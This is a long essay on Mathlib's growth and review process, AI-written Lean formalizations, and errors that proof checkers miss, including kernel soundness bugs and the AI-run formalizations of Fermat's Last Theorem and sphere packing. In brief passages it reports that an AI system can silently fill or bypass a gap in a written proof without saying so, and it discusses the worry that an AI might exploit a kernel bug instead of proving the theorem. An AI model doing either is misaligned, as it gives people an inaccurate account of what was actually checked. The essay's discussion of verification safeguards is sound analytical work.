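People have been adding to Mathlib, the library that most Lean projects build on, since 2017. It has no end point, unlike the Carleson project, whose volunteers could stop once they had proved their theorem. GitHub keeps a public record of each proposed change to Mathlib, the comments on it and whether a maintainer merged it. These records can be used to check some of what participants say about large collaborations, such as Mario Carneiro's view that a volunteer project can keep growing if the number of maintainers rises in step with the number of contributors.

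### Growth in code and people

According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), Mathlib grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines of code in two years. Lean FRO, an organization that develops Lean, reported 1.56 million lines in June 2024. Later figures come from *Growing mathlib* (October 2025) and the more recent *Introduction to Mathlib*, two talks by Michael Rothgang, a mathematician in Bonn who works on Mathlib's review tools.

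| Date | Lines of code | Contributors | Reviewers | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 140,000 | 73 | – | 11 |
| June 2024 | 1.56 million | More than 300 | – | – |
| October 2025 | About 2 million | 650 | 53 | 26 |
| 2026 | More than 2 million | 770 | 60 | 28 |

Dashes mark missing figures. Reviewers are experienced contributors who can recommend a pull request for merging. The reviewer figures include the maintainers, the only people able to give final approval.

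The number of contributors has grown more than tenfold since 2019, but the number of maintainers has grown only two and a half times. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, write that the number of maintainers "keeps growing steadily", but Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28, the same number as in 2026. Carneiro's condition has therefore not held, although the comparison exaggerates the gap. The contributor total includes people who made one small change years ago and left, while the maintainer total includes only current maintainers.

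Mathlib grew by roughly 300,000 lines a year between 2019 and June 2024, and at about the same rate over the next 16 months, even as more people joined. These rates are approximate because people count lines in different ways. The count on the project's statistics page reached two million in October 2025, but a count in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, which left out some files, was about 1.9 million.

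### How unevenly people share the work

Every change needs the approval of one of the 28 maintainers, who make up less than 4% of everyone who has contributed. Reviewers share some of the work by recommending changes for approval. Of the 4,986 merged pull requests that Rothgang examined, about a third (1,659) had a reviewer's recommendation before they reached a maintainer.

A few people also do much of the repair work. Between 2021 and 2023, contributors moved about a million lines of Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was in effect a different language. To save time, they worked around some problems and left more than 5,000 notes in the code about them. Baanen and colleagues report that three people, Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, dealt with over two thirds of these notes in the first quarter of 2025.

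The amount of code people wrote is a poor measure of who mattered most. In the Equational Theories Project, this measure would favour Nicholas Carlini, whose program generated proofs in bulk, over Matthew Bolan, who at first contributed mathematics without knowing Lean. AI has made such counts even less informative. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that his collaborator Lukas Liehr had no experience with Lean before March 2026 but had produced several million lines by November. That is probably more than all of Mathlib.

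Counts of commits, the saved changes in a repository, have similar problems. They don't include advice given on the forum or ideas that someone else formalized. Some commits name an AI system as a co-author, but this label is voluntary and people disagree about when to add it. In the Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether code was still his own if he had used Claude to search for theorem names and copied parts of its answers.

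Contributor totals omit people who gave up before anyone merged their work. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which uses Mathlib's review history, covers 37,249 closed pull requests, at least 4,462 of which closed without a merge. Some of those authors may have left in frustration, but others may have resubmitted the work in a different form.

### Why people review code that already compiles

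Mathlib's reviewers mainly look for problems other than false theorems. In *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020) point out that logical coherence is only one of many properties a library should have. Another is that its parts should work together, including in situations their authors never considered.

Definitions should therefore be general. A calculus textbook might define derivatives only for functions of real numbers. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* explains that Mathlib's definition also covers the p-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory. The narrower definition would compile, but a number theorist would later have to rewrite it or add a second one. For the same reason, reviewers ask whether a theorem needs all its assumptions. If one is unnecessary, everyone who uses the theorem has to prove that assumption needlessly.

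A lemma's name and location matter because people who can't find it can't reuse it, and may write it again. Renaming a badly named theorem can break other people's code, so Mathlib keeps the old name working for several months and shows users a warning that gives the new name.

A correct definition can also slow down the whole library. To apply a theorem about groups to the integers, for example, Lean has to search Mathlib for the fact that the integers are a group. Mathlib used to have separate definitions for many combinations of an algebraic structure and an ordering, such as ordered groups and linearly ordered groups, and Lean searched through them even when order was irrelevant. Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the ordering, which cut the time Lean spent on such searches by 20% and made Mathlib compile 6% faster.

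Maintainers also promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely, so they want proofs that won't break easily. Suppose a proof uses the tactic simp, which simplifies a formula with whatever suitable lemmas the library contains, and then replaces a particular expression in the result. If someone later adds a lemma that lets simp simplify the formula further, that expression may no longer be there, and the proof will fail. One of Mathlib's dozens of linters, programs that check code for style and common mistakes, warns about this pattern. These automated checks leave reviewers more time to consider design.

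*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of how often compiling is not enough for a pull request to be accepted. Its data set includes the accepted versions of 11,409 pull requests. For 3,687 of these, about a third, the researchers also found an earlier version that passed the build checks but was revised by its author before a maintainer accepted the pull request. The true share could be higher, because the records of old checks are incomplete. However, some authors may have made the changes on their own initiative.

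Reviewers can't examine very large submissions this closely. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, maintainers merged 91% of pull requests that added at most ten lines, but only 6.5% of the 92 that added more than 1,000. Most of those 92 had no review, and the study describes them as abandoned bulk imports. The Equational Theories Project could accept far larger submissions because its participants mainly needed to know that the answers were right, and nobody planned to build a library on most of the proofs.

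### One pull request in review

Baanen and colleagues reproduce part of Mathlib's review dashboard from 2025, which lists pull request 25491. The pull request's author wanted to add free monads, a construction from functional programming that represents the steps of a program as data, so people can reason about the steps without running them. The change consisted of 696 new lines in five files.

Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib* describes the review procedure. After the automatic tests pass, the pull request joins the review queue. A reviewer who wants changes leaves comments and adds the label "awaiting-author". The author makes the changes and removes the label, and the next round begins. When a reviewer is satisfied, the label "maintainer-merge" marks the code as ready for the maintainers. If a maintainer approves it, a program called bors tests it once more with the current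 version of Mathlib and merges it.

Pull request 25491 had reached the "maintainer-merge" stage. It had two approvals and 146 comments, about one for every five lines of code. But it had no assigned reviewer, and its status had not changed for a month. It had spent 66 days in review, not counting the periods when the author was making changes.

Another pull request, a first step towards the Erdős–Stone theorem in graph theory, had a similar delay with much less discussion. It added 323 lines and had 19 comments and a reviewer's recommendation. According to Lean Community's *Maintainers page*, it had spent 69 days in review. Both examples come from lists that help maintainers find work needing their attention, so these pull requests probably waited longer than most.

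This procedure still relies partly on personal trust. A maintainer can "delegate" a pull request, which means trusting the author to make the last corrections and merge it without another review. Strangers can submit proofs, but under rules proposed in 2022 and preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive, reviewers need a record of good submissions and constructive comments, and people become maintainers by invitation from the existing ones.

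### The queue

The shortage of reviewers predates AI-written proofs. In July 2022, Commelin told the Lean forum in *PSA* (2022) that the review queue had "sky-rocketed" and that the maintainers were working on a long-term solution to this "minor crisis". Two months later they had a plan for the team of reviewers.

The number of open pull requests has continued to rise. The *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* listed 1,065 on 16 September 2024. A year later, Mathlib's contribution guide put the number at just under 2,000.

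Most of these pull requests were not waiting for a reviewer. Some were unfinished, some conflicted with newer code, and others depended on another pull request or needed changes from their authors. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, a plan for October 2025 to September 2026, calls the review queue "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth". It puts the backlog at about 300 and the median wait at around two weeks. A pull request that needs three rounds of review can therefore spend about six weeks waiting for replies.

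The Initiative, a philanthropic programme, planned to set up a professional editorial team of research mathematicians to sort new submissions, do first reviews and find suitable experts. It aimed to have 90% of review rounds answered within a week by September 2026. Many of Mathlib's maintainers have other full-time duties, such as teaching and supervising students.

The queue also affects which mathematics gets into the library. According to the contribution guide, maintainers may turn down a subject that none of them knows well, because the code would be hard for them to maintain. The guide encourages contributors to look for their own reviewers, who don't have to be maintainers, or to publish a separate library that depends on Mathlib.

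### Rules for AI-written contributions

Mathlib allows AI-written code. Under its guide, contributors should name the AI tools they used and explain how they used them. They must also understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit.

The disclosure rule began in September with a forum thread, *policy proposal* (Rothgang, 2025). Rothgang argued that people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, so he would review their code differently. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer, added that reviewers could give more useful feedback if they knew how someone had produced the code. Violeta Hernández was concerned about decisions the AI makes without the contributor noticing.

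Alfredo Moreira-Rosa disagreed. He expected everyone to use AI eventually and thought reviewers should judge the quality of the code, as they would if a friend had helped to write it. He was more worried about people flooding the project with poor submissions. Niels Voss warned that if reviewers treated AI-assisted work less favourably, contributors would have a reason to hide it. This is a serious weakness because the rule depends on contributors being honest.

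The guide tells people who want to help without learning Lean that, as of March 2026, AI-written code "fails to meet that bar by a ..." and that reviewing such a submission takes maintainers more effort than it is worth. A contributor can now generate code much faster than a maintainer can read it, and the kernel does not correct this imbalance.

AI reviewers might help, but the systems that Xie and colleagues tested were not good enough. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, 500 accepted versions of pull requests and 500 versions that authors later revised or maintainers never merged. All 1,000 compiled. Codex correctly identified 92% of the accepted versions but only 12% of the others. Its average was 52%, compared with 50% for approving everything. Even a good reviewer might not score close to 100%, since some authors abandon or change their work for reasons that don't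 appear in the code.

The guide's assessment of AI-written code may already be out of date. Taylor calls the code that AI produced in February 2026 "extremely poor quality" but says it had improved dramatically by November. He still thinks Mathlib-level formalization led by people gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but oppose doing it as quickly as possible. They think a poorly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

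Some mathematicians are using AI to build libraries outside Mathlib. Taylor's collaborator David Muñoz-Lahoz started one for Banach lattices, a subject in analysis, and built its core theory within two months. In Lean FRO's Tau Ceti project, mathematicians choose the goals, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every pull request before it can merge.

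## Errors that a proof checker does not catch

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard posted a short definition on his blog, Xena. In slightly different notation, it reads:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false. Lean still compiles it, because the code only defines a claim and doesn't try to prove it. To repair the definition, one can require x, y and z to be positive:

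```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

Nobody could have proved the first version, so anyone who tried would have found the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone typed x < 0 instead of x > 0 in the repaired version. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true regardless of any facts about powers, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it.

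### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing an announcement that someone has checked a theorem in Lean, especially if an AI system wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

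A mathematician who knows Lean can usually answer the first question easily. Answering the second can require a very large computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code might delete files.

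The third question matters because a contributor could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. The command that exposes a leftover "sorry" also lists any such axiom.

The small website Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 Lean files that its pages described as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26. But two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others, though unedited, now depended on the axiom of choice, which the pages had not listed. In one case, the new version of Lean proved a routine fact about numbers in a different way that used the axiom. This was harmless, since most mathematicians accept it. More seriously, 13 statements on the website went beyond what the Lean files proved.

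### The Lean code in OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the claims in the papers. In mid-November Buzzard reported that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

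He did find that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI mentions formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

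Buzzard also writes that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with Lean code, whereas 290 is 40% of 722. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, and OpenAI's announcement gives no number. The figures may count different things. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to part of the release, groups related papers into families and marks which families have a formalization, so one formalization can go with several papers. The difference hardly affects Buzzard's finding, because 38 is 13% of 290 and 12% of 325.

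Three papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This suggests that the formalized papers are safer, but three retractions are too few to show by how much.

Some of the formal statements are easy to inspect. One of the most important results in the release was that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of this result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

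### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof of the conjecture.

The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions a reader would need to check, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

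In his view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument is good, but it works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. If the statement is only that every simple group is on the list, it would still be true if someone added a superfluous entry.

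### How often formal statements are unfaithful

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 43% of the statements its system proved were faithful to the original problem. This estimate comes from a small audit of a fairly weak system. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign that automated checks of faithfulness are imperfect.

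Bourigault and colleagues used 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style maths problems. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Another model of the same size translated the most common answers into Lean statements, and a program searched for proofs. This produced 314 proved statements, which the researchers sorted automatically:

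| Type of statement | Share of the 314 |
|---|---|
| True arithmetic | 40.1% |
| A true claim about divisors, existence and so on ("structural") | 33.4% |
| Trivial, such as X = X | 22.9% |
| Apparently false | 2.5% |

One person then examined 45 examples. All six of the arithmetic statements in this sample were faithful, and none of the six structural ones were. For a problem whose answer is 129, for instance, Lean had proved that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true whatever the problem was. The "apparently false" examples were true statements that the sorting program had misread.

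The 43% comes from applying the audit's results for each type of statement to all 314 statements. It is a rough estimate, because even with six out of six arithmetic statements faithful, the true rate for that type could plausibly be as low as 54%. Bourigault and colleagues describe the audit as a diagnostic exercise. The 43% applies to the general model, which got proofs for 28% of the problems, and not to the model trained specifically for Lean, which got proofs for 79%.

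A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on easy problems. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements and a much smaller model tried to prove them. When the statements used the correct answers, the researchers' software flagged 9.6% of the proved MATH-500 statements as unfaithful. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is harder, it flagged 75% of the proved statements for 2024 and 87.5% for 2025.

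Unfaithful statements were probably overrepresented among the small prover's successes, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol misstated most of the AIME problems. The prover solved only 17.8% of the 2024 statements and 9.3% of the 2025 statements. It probably failed on most of the correct statements because the problems were hard, while mistakes often made a statement easier to prove. If a weak prover quickly solves a hard problem, that is a reason to recheck the statement.

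### How well people and models judge faithfulness

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), up to three people reviewed each of 59 AI-written formalizations, and the majority judged 47 of them faithful. A panel of language models agreed with the majority on 54 of the 59. The panel approved 46, and the human majority judged 44 of those faithful. The panel's rejections were less reliable. It rejected seven formalizations that compiled, and the human majority judged three of those faithful.

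The three reviewers sometimes disagreed. When the researchers required all three to agree, only 32 of 44 statements that the models had approved still counted as faithful.

People also missed at least one mistake. The majority approved a theorem whose Lean version used a condition called HasSum to say that an infinite series of real numbers has a certain total. In ordinary mathematics, one adds the terms in order and sees whether the running total settles down. HasSum requires the same total in every order, which is a stronger condition. The series

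1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

has a total of about 0.693 in the ordinary sense, but rearranging its terms can change the total, so HasSum fails. The Lean theorem therefore left out series that the original covered. A later check in Lean revealed the mistake.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes two ways for a language model to judge a formal statement. In the first, the model compares the Lean statement directly with the textbook. In the second, one model, given only the Lean code, translates it back into ordinary language, and another compares that translation with the textbook. Either way, the judge checks whether the formal statement and the original imply each other. If the formal statement implies the original but not the reverse, it is stronger, which is acceptable. The theorem with HasSum should fail because it does not imply the original.

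The judge has to read "implies" as "follows without much further work", because in strict logic any two true statements imply each other. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, uses the same AI system to write the code, translate it back and judge the result, and warns that the judge may therefore repeat the original misunderstanding.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written proof

A paper can be wrong even if the formal statement of its theorem is faithful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI system can pass Lean's check by finding a different proof from the one it was asked to translate. If the written proof has a gap, the system may fill or avoid it without reporting it.

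OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that they stop being well behaved after a finite time. It also published a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is still proved, but someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true can't assume that Lean has checked the written argument.

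Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts and doesn't show how often AI systems misread ordinary papers, so audits are still useful.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

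The kernel itself can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, and the kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong in the kernel.

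Lean users define new types by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This is called a nested definition because "tree" appears inside "list of trees". To check such a definition, the kernel first converts it into one without nesting.

Some types also have a parameter that isn't used to build their values. The conversion dropped these parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. Someone could supply an invalid expression for one and use it to prove a contradiction. In Lean's logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including the claim that the Collatz conjecture is false.

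Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same expression and rejects it. Kumar's code bypassed the elaborator by building the definition and sending it directly to the kernel. De Moura mentions no genuine theorem that depended on the bug.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. They later made the kernel also check that these parameters behave as parameters should.

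### Why a second kernel missed it

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of a different bug from the one in Lean's kernel. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, but the version that checked the disproof was a week old. The proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never examined and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

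In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who has long worked on Isabelle, doubts the value of second kernels. One reason is that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares extra checking to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same time as the first. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

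De Moura draws the opposite conclusion. The false proof needed two separate bugs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. After the incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in security. They found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. This search was deliberate, so it doesn't quite answer Paulson's point about past experience, but it shows that a second kernel can catch real faults.

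Some people suggested restricting the code that can send definitions to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could instead write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

AI has made such bugs easier to find. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding another soundness bug a few days before the Collatz disproof. Some people worry that an AI system might look for a bug because finding one is easier than proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

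Software around the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits describes a case where Lean displayed check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was not in the kernel's rules but in a function that extracts part of a text, which went wrong when given an extremely large starting position. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

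### The reliability of Lean's logic

All these bugs were mistakes in software. A flaw in Lean's logical rules would be worse, because every correctly written kernel would share it.

Hales begins his discussion of Lean's reliability with this question. Lean uses a form of type theory, whereas most mathematicians think of set theory as the foundation of their subject. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate between the two. Translating type theory into set theory requires extra axioms, which say that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. Set theorists have long studied these axioms.

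As a result, if Lean's rules led to a contradiction, this strengthened set theory would contain one too. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, have since shown that Lean can prove a statement in second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of them, exactly when the strengthened set theory can. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture are both such statements.

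These results give mathematicians good reason to trust Lean's rules about as much as they trust set theory. They don't show that any particular kernel implements those rules correctly.

### Comparator

Lean's developers recommend Comparator for checking proofs from people or AI systems that might be dishonest. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem's statement and definitions but no proof. Comparator compiles the contributor's code in a sandbox and exports the result. It then checks that the contributor proved exactly the statement in the challenge and used only permitted axioms. It also passes the exported proof to the kernel.

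This prevents a contributor from quietly changing a definition, adding an axiom or interfering with the kernel while it runs. Comparator users were safe from the bug that Hulin found, because exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel.

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), people could exploit the Collatz bug even when Comparator was in use, because the fault was in the kernel that Comparator relied on. Several of the other bugs also affected Comparator unless people used an external kernel such as nanoda as well, according to notes on a later version in The Lean Language Reference. The public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default.

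Comparator also can't check whether the challenge states the right theorem. OpenAI's Lean code for paper 194 is in a folder of Comparator challenges. The tool can confirm that the code proves Corollary 5.4, but a person has to notice that the paper promised more than that.

### Independent and verified kernels

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that runs a project through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless the set theory used in the proof is contradictory. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who had also worked on the Equational Theories Project. In November people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

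The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's source code. But the compiler that turns that code into a program could have a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. The check is still partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. However, a single fault would cause trouble only if it affected both kernels in just the right way.

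Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, so speed is not a problem for a library of ordinary size. But de Moura says the present system for external kernels won't scale to the largest projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

### Tests and human review

More kernels don't help with misstated theorems, so the remaining safeguards depend on people understanding what the statement means.

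One way to check definitions is to prove simple facts about them, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment's team did. Trying zeros in Buzzard's first version of Fermat's Last Theorem would have revealed the mistake immediately, and testing HasSum on the alternating series above would have shown that it was too strict. But both tests are obvious only to someone who already suspects the problem.

Another safeguard is to have people write or review the statements and leave the proofs to AI. Garg's library for research in economics and computation contains 11 fully formalized papers, seven of them Garg's own. For each paper, a short file contains only the definitions and theorem statements, while the proofs can run to more than 100,000 lines. A web page shows each Lean statement beside the original so that a person can record whether they match. Authors are well placed to judge this because they know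 what they meant.

Formalizing a paper can also expose gaps in it. Lean required an assumption that one paper had left implicit, namely that certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1. Garg still calls human review the main bottleneck, because the reviewer has to know Lean as well as the subject.

Chen and colleagues designed a platform, Prove2Me, to limit this work even when many people contribute. Before a project starts, people review its goal, the definitions behind it and the main intermediate results. AI agents can then add any number of smaller theorems that nobody has to read. The amount of human review therefore doesn't grow with the number of contributors, though it does depend on how much of the subject Mathlib already covers. To formalize a proof of the Hodge conjecture, people would still have to review the 10,000 lines needed to state it.

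## Formalization by AI agents in 2026

Volunteers wrote almost all the proofs in the PFR and Carleson projects. In 2026, AI agents finished formalizing two famous theorems while groups of people were still working on them, so the contributions of the people and the agents can be compared. The comparisons are rough, because companies chose the theorems and had more reason to publicize successes than failures.

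### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Tianyi Peng is a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University builds tools for AI formalization. In August 2026 he tested whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete proof in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 theorems, used 29,500 of them in the final proof, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

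The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's proof. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would give an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, with very unusual properties. The proof shows that this curve would have to correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, of a kind that doesn't exist. The argument relies on several deep theorems, which the agents proved only in the special cases they needed. On the fifth morning, they allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of the work on one of these, a theorem of Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

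Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes suggested priorities, as in Peng's instruction "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and usually checked that each was true before any agent tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. A false statement couldn't have made the final theorem wrong, but the agents could have wasted days trying to prove it.

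The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and, according to Chen and colleagues, duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after Peng's team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and his collaborators had designed. It showed how the theorems depended on each other, so agents could see what to prove next, and it let them search for existing results. Human volunteers had the same problems in the Equational Theories Project, where the organizers solved them with a task board and web tools. Peng has an interest in the platform's success, and Anthropic describes no controlled comparison. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate.

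### Buzzard's five-year project

Kevin Buzzard reports on Xena that he compiled the code and ran Comparator on it. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. The goal matches Mathlib's short statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so nobody has to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems to know what the agents proved.

Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million grant. Anthropic does not give the cost, but says the run used about six billion output tokens (the small pieces of text a language model produces), or about 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

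The agents went further than Buzzard had promised to go, but they didn't write the interactive guide he had promised his funder, and he doubts Anthropic will. Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, so Buzzard still has work to do on the library too.

He writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization, because hardly anyone doubted the theorem. He is excited about what it shows about AI. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, they may soon be able to check new research as people write it and find papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly proved.

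The agents did work that volunteers would otherwise have done in the coming years, but they also depended on earlier work by people. They used Mathlib throughout, a library that had taken people nearly a decade to build. They followed the blueprint of Buzzard's project for the opening steps, and adapted 106 files from that project and another called flt-regular. Buzzard notes that their main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and that four mathematicians had already formalized a result that covers the smaller odd primes.

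### The sphere-packing dispute

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal balls in eight-dimensional space. This packing fills about 25% of the space. She later won a Fields Medal for this work. In early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on an exchange in Lausanne, began to formalize her proof.

The Sphere Packing Project's maintainers have published a history of what followed. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint and several mathematicians joined. In June 2025 they opened the project to the public, and from October volunteers met every week for a "packathon". The team also welcomed help from AI companies. That autumn, a start-up called Math, Inc. showed them that its AI agent, Gauss, had filled 30 gaps in the project. One was a version of an integral that the team had been stuck on for months. The company submitted some of these proofs and then stopped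 communicating.

On 30 January 2026 the company's chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and told him Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says this took five days and that the team had expected to need another six months. Gauss then spent two weeks formalizing the 24-dimensional case from the original paper.

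The team checked that Gauss hadn't changed any of their definitions or added axioms, and agreed to a joint announcement. But they were shocked. Hariharan told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that they had put two years of work into the project. They had also planned to use part of it for a student's undergraduate thesis.

In the same article, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. explains that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and the result surprised the company too. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he says. He understands why it might have looked as if the company was deliberately hiding its progress, and promises to be more careful.

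In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, Jeremy Avigad (2026), presents the case against the company and repeats Matt Ballard's description of the episode as "drive-by proving". Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand it better and to build a library that others could use. They feared that if the company declared the project finished, nobody would have a reason to improve the code. They also worried that the early-career researchers who had done most of the planning would get no credit. Avigad adds that Math, Inc. cooperated over the announcement and promised to help improve the code. The announcement does credit the team's blueprint and definitions.

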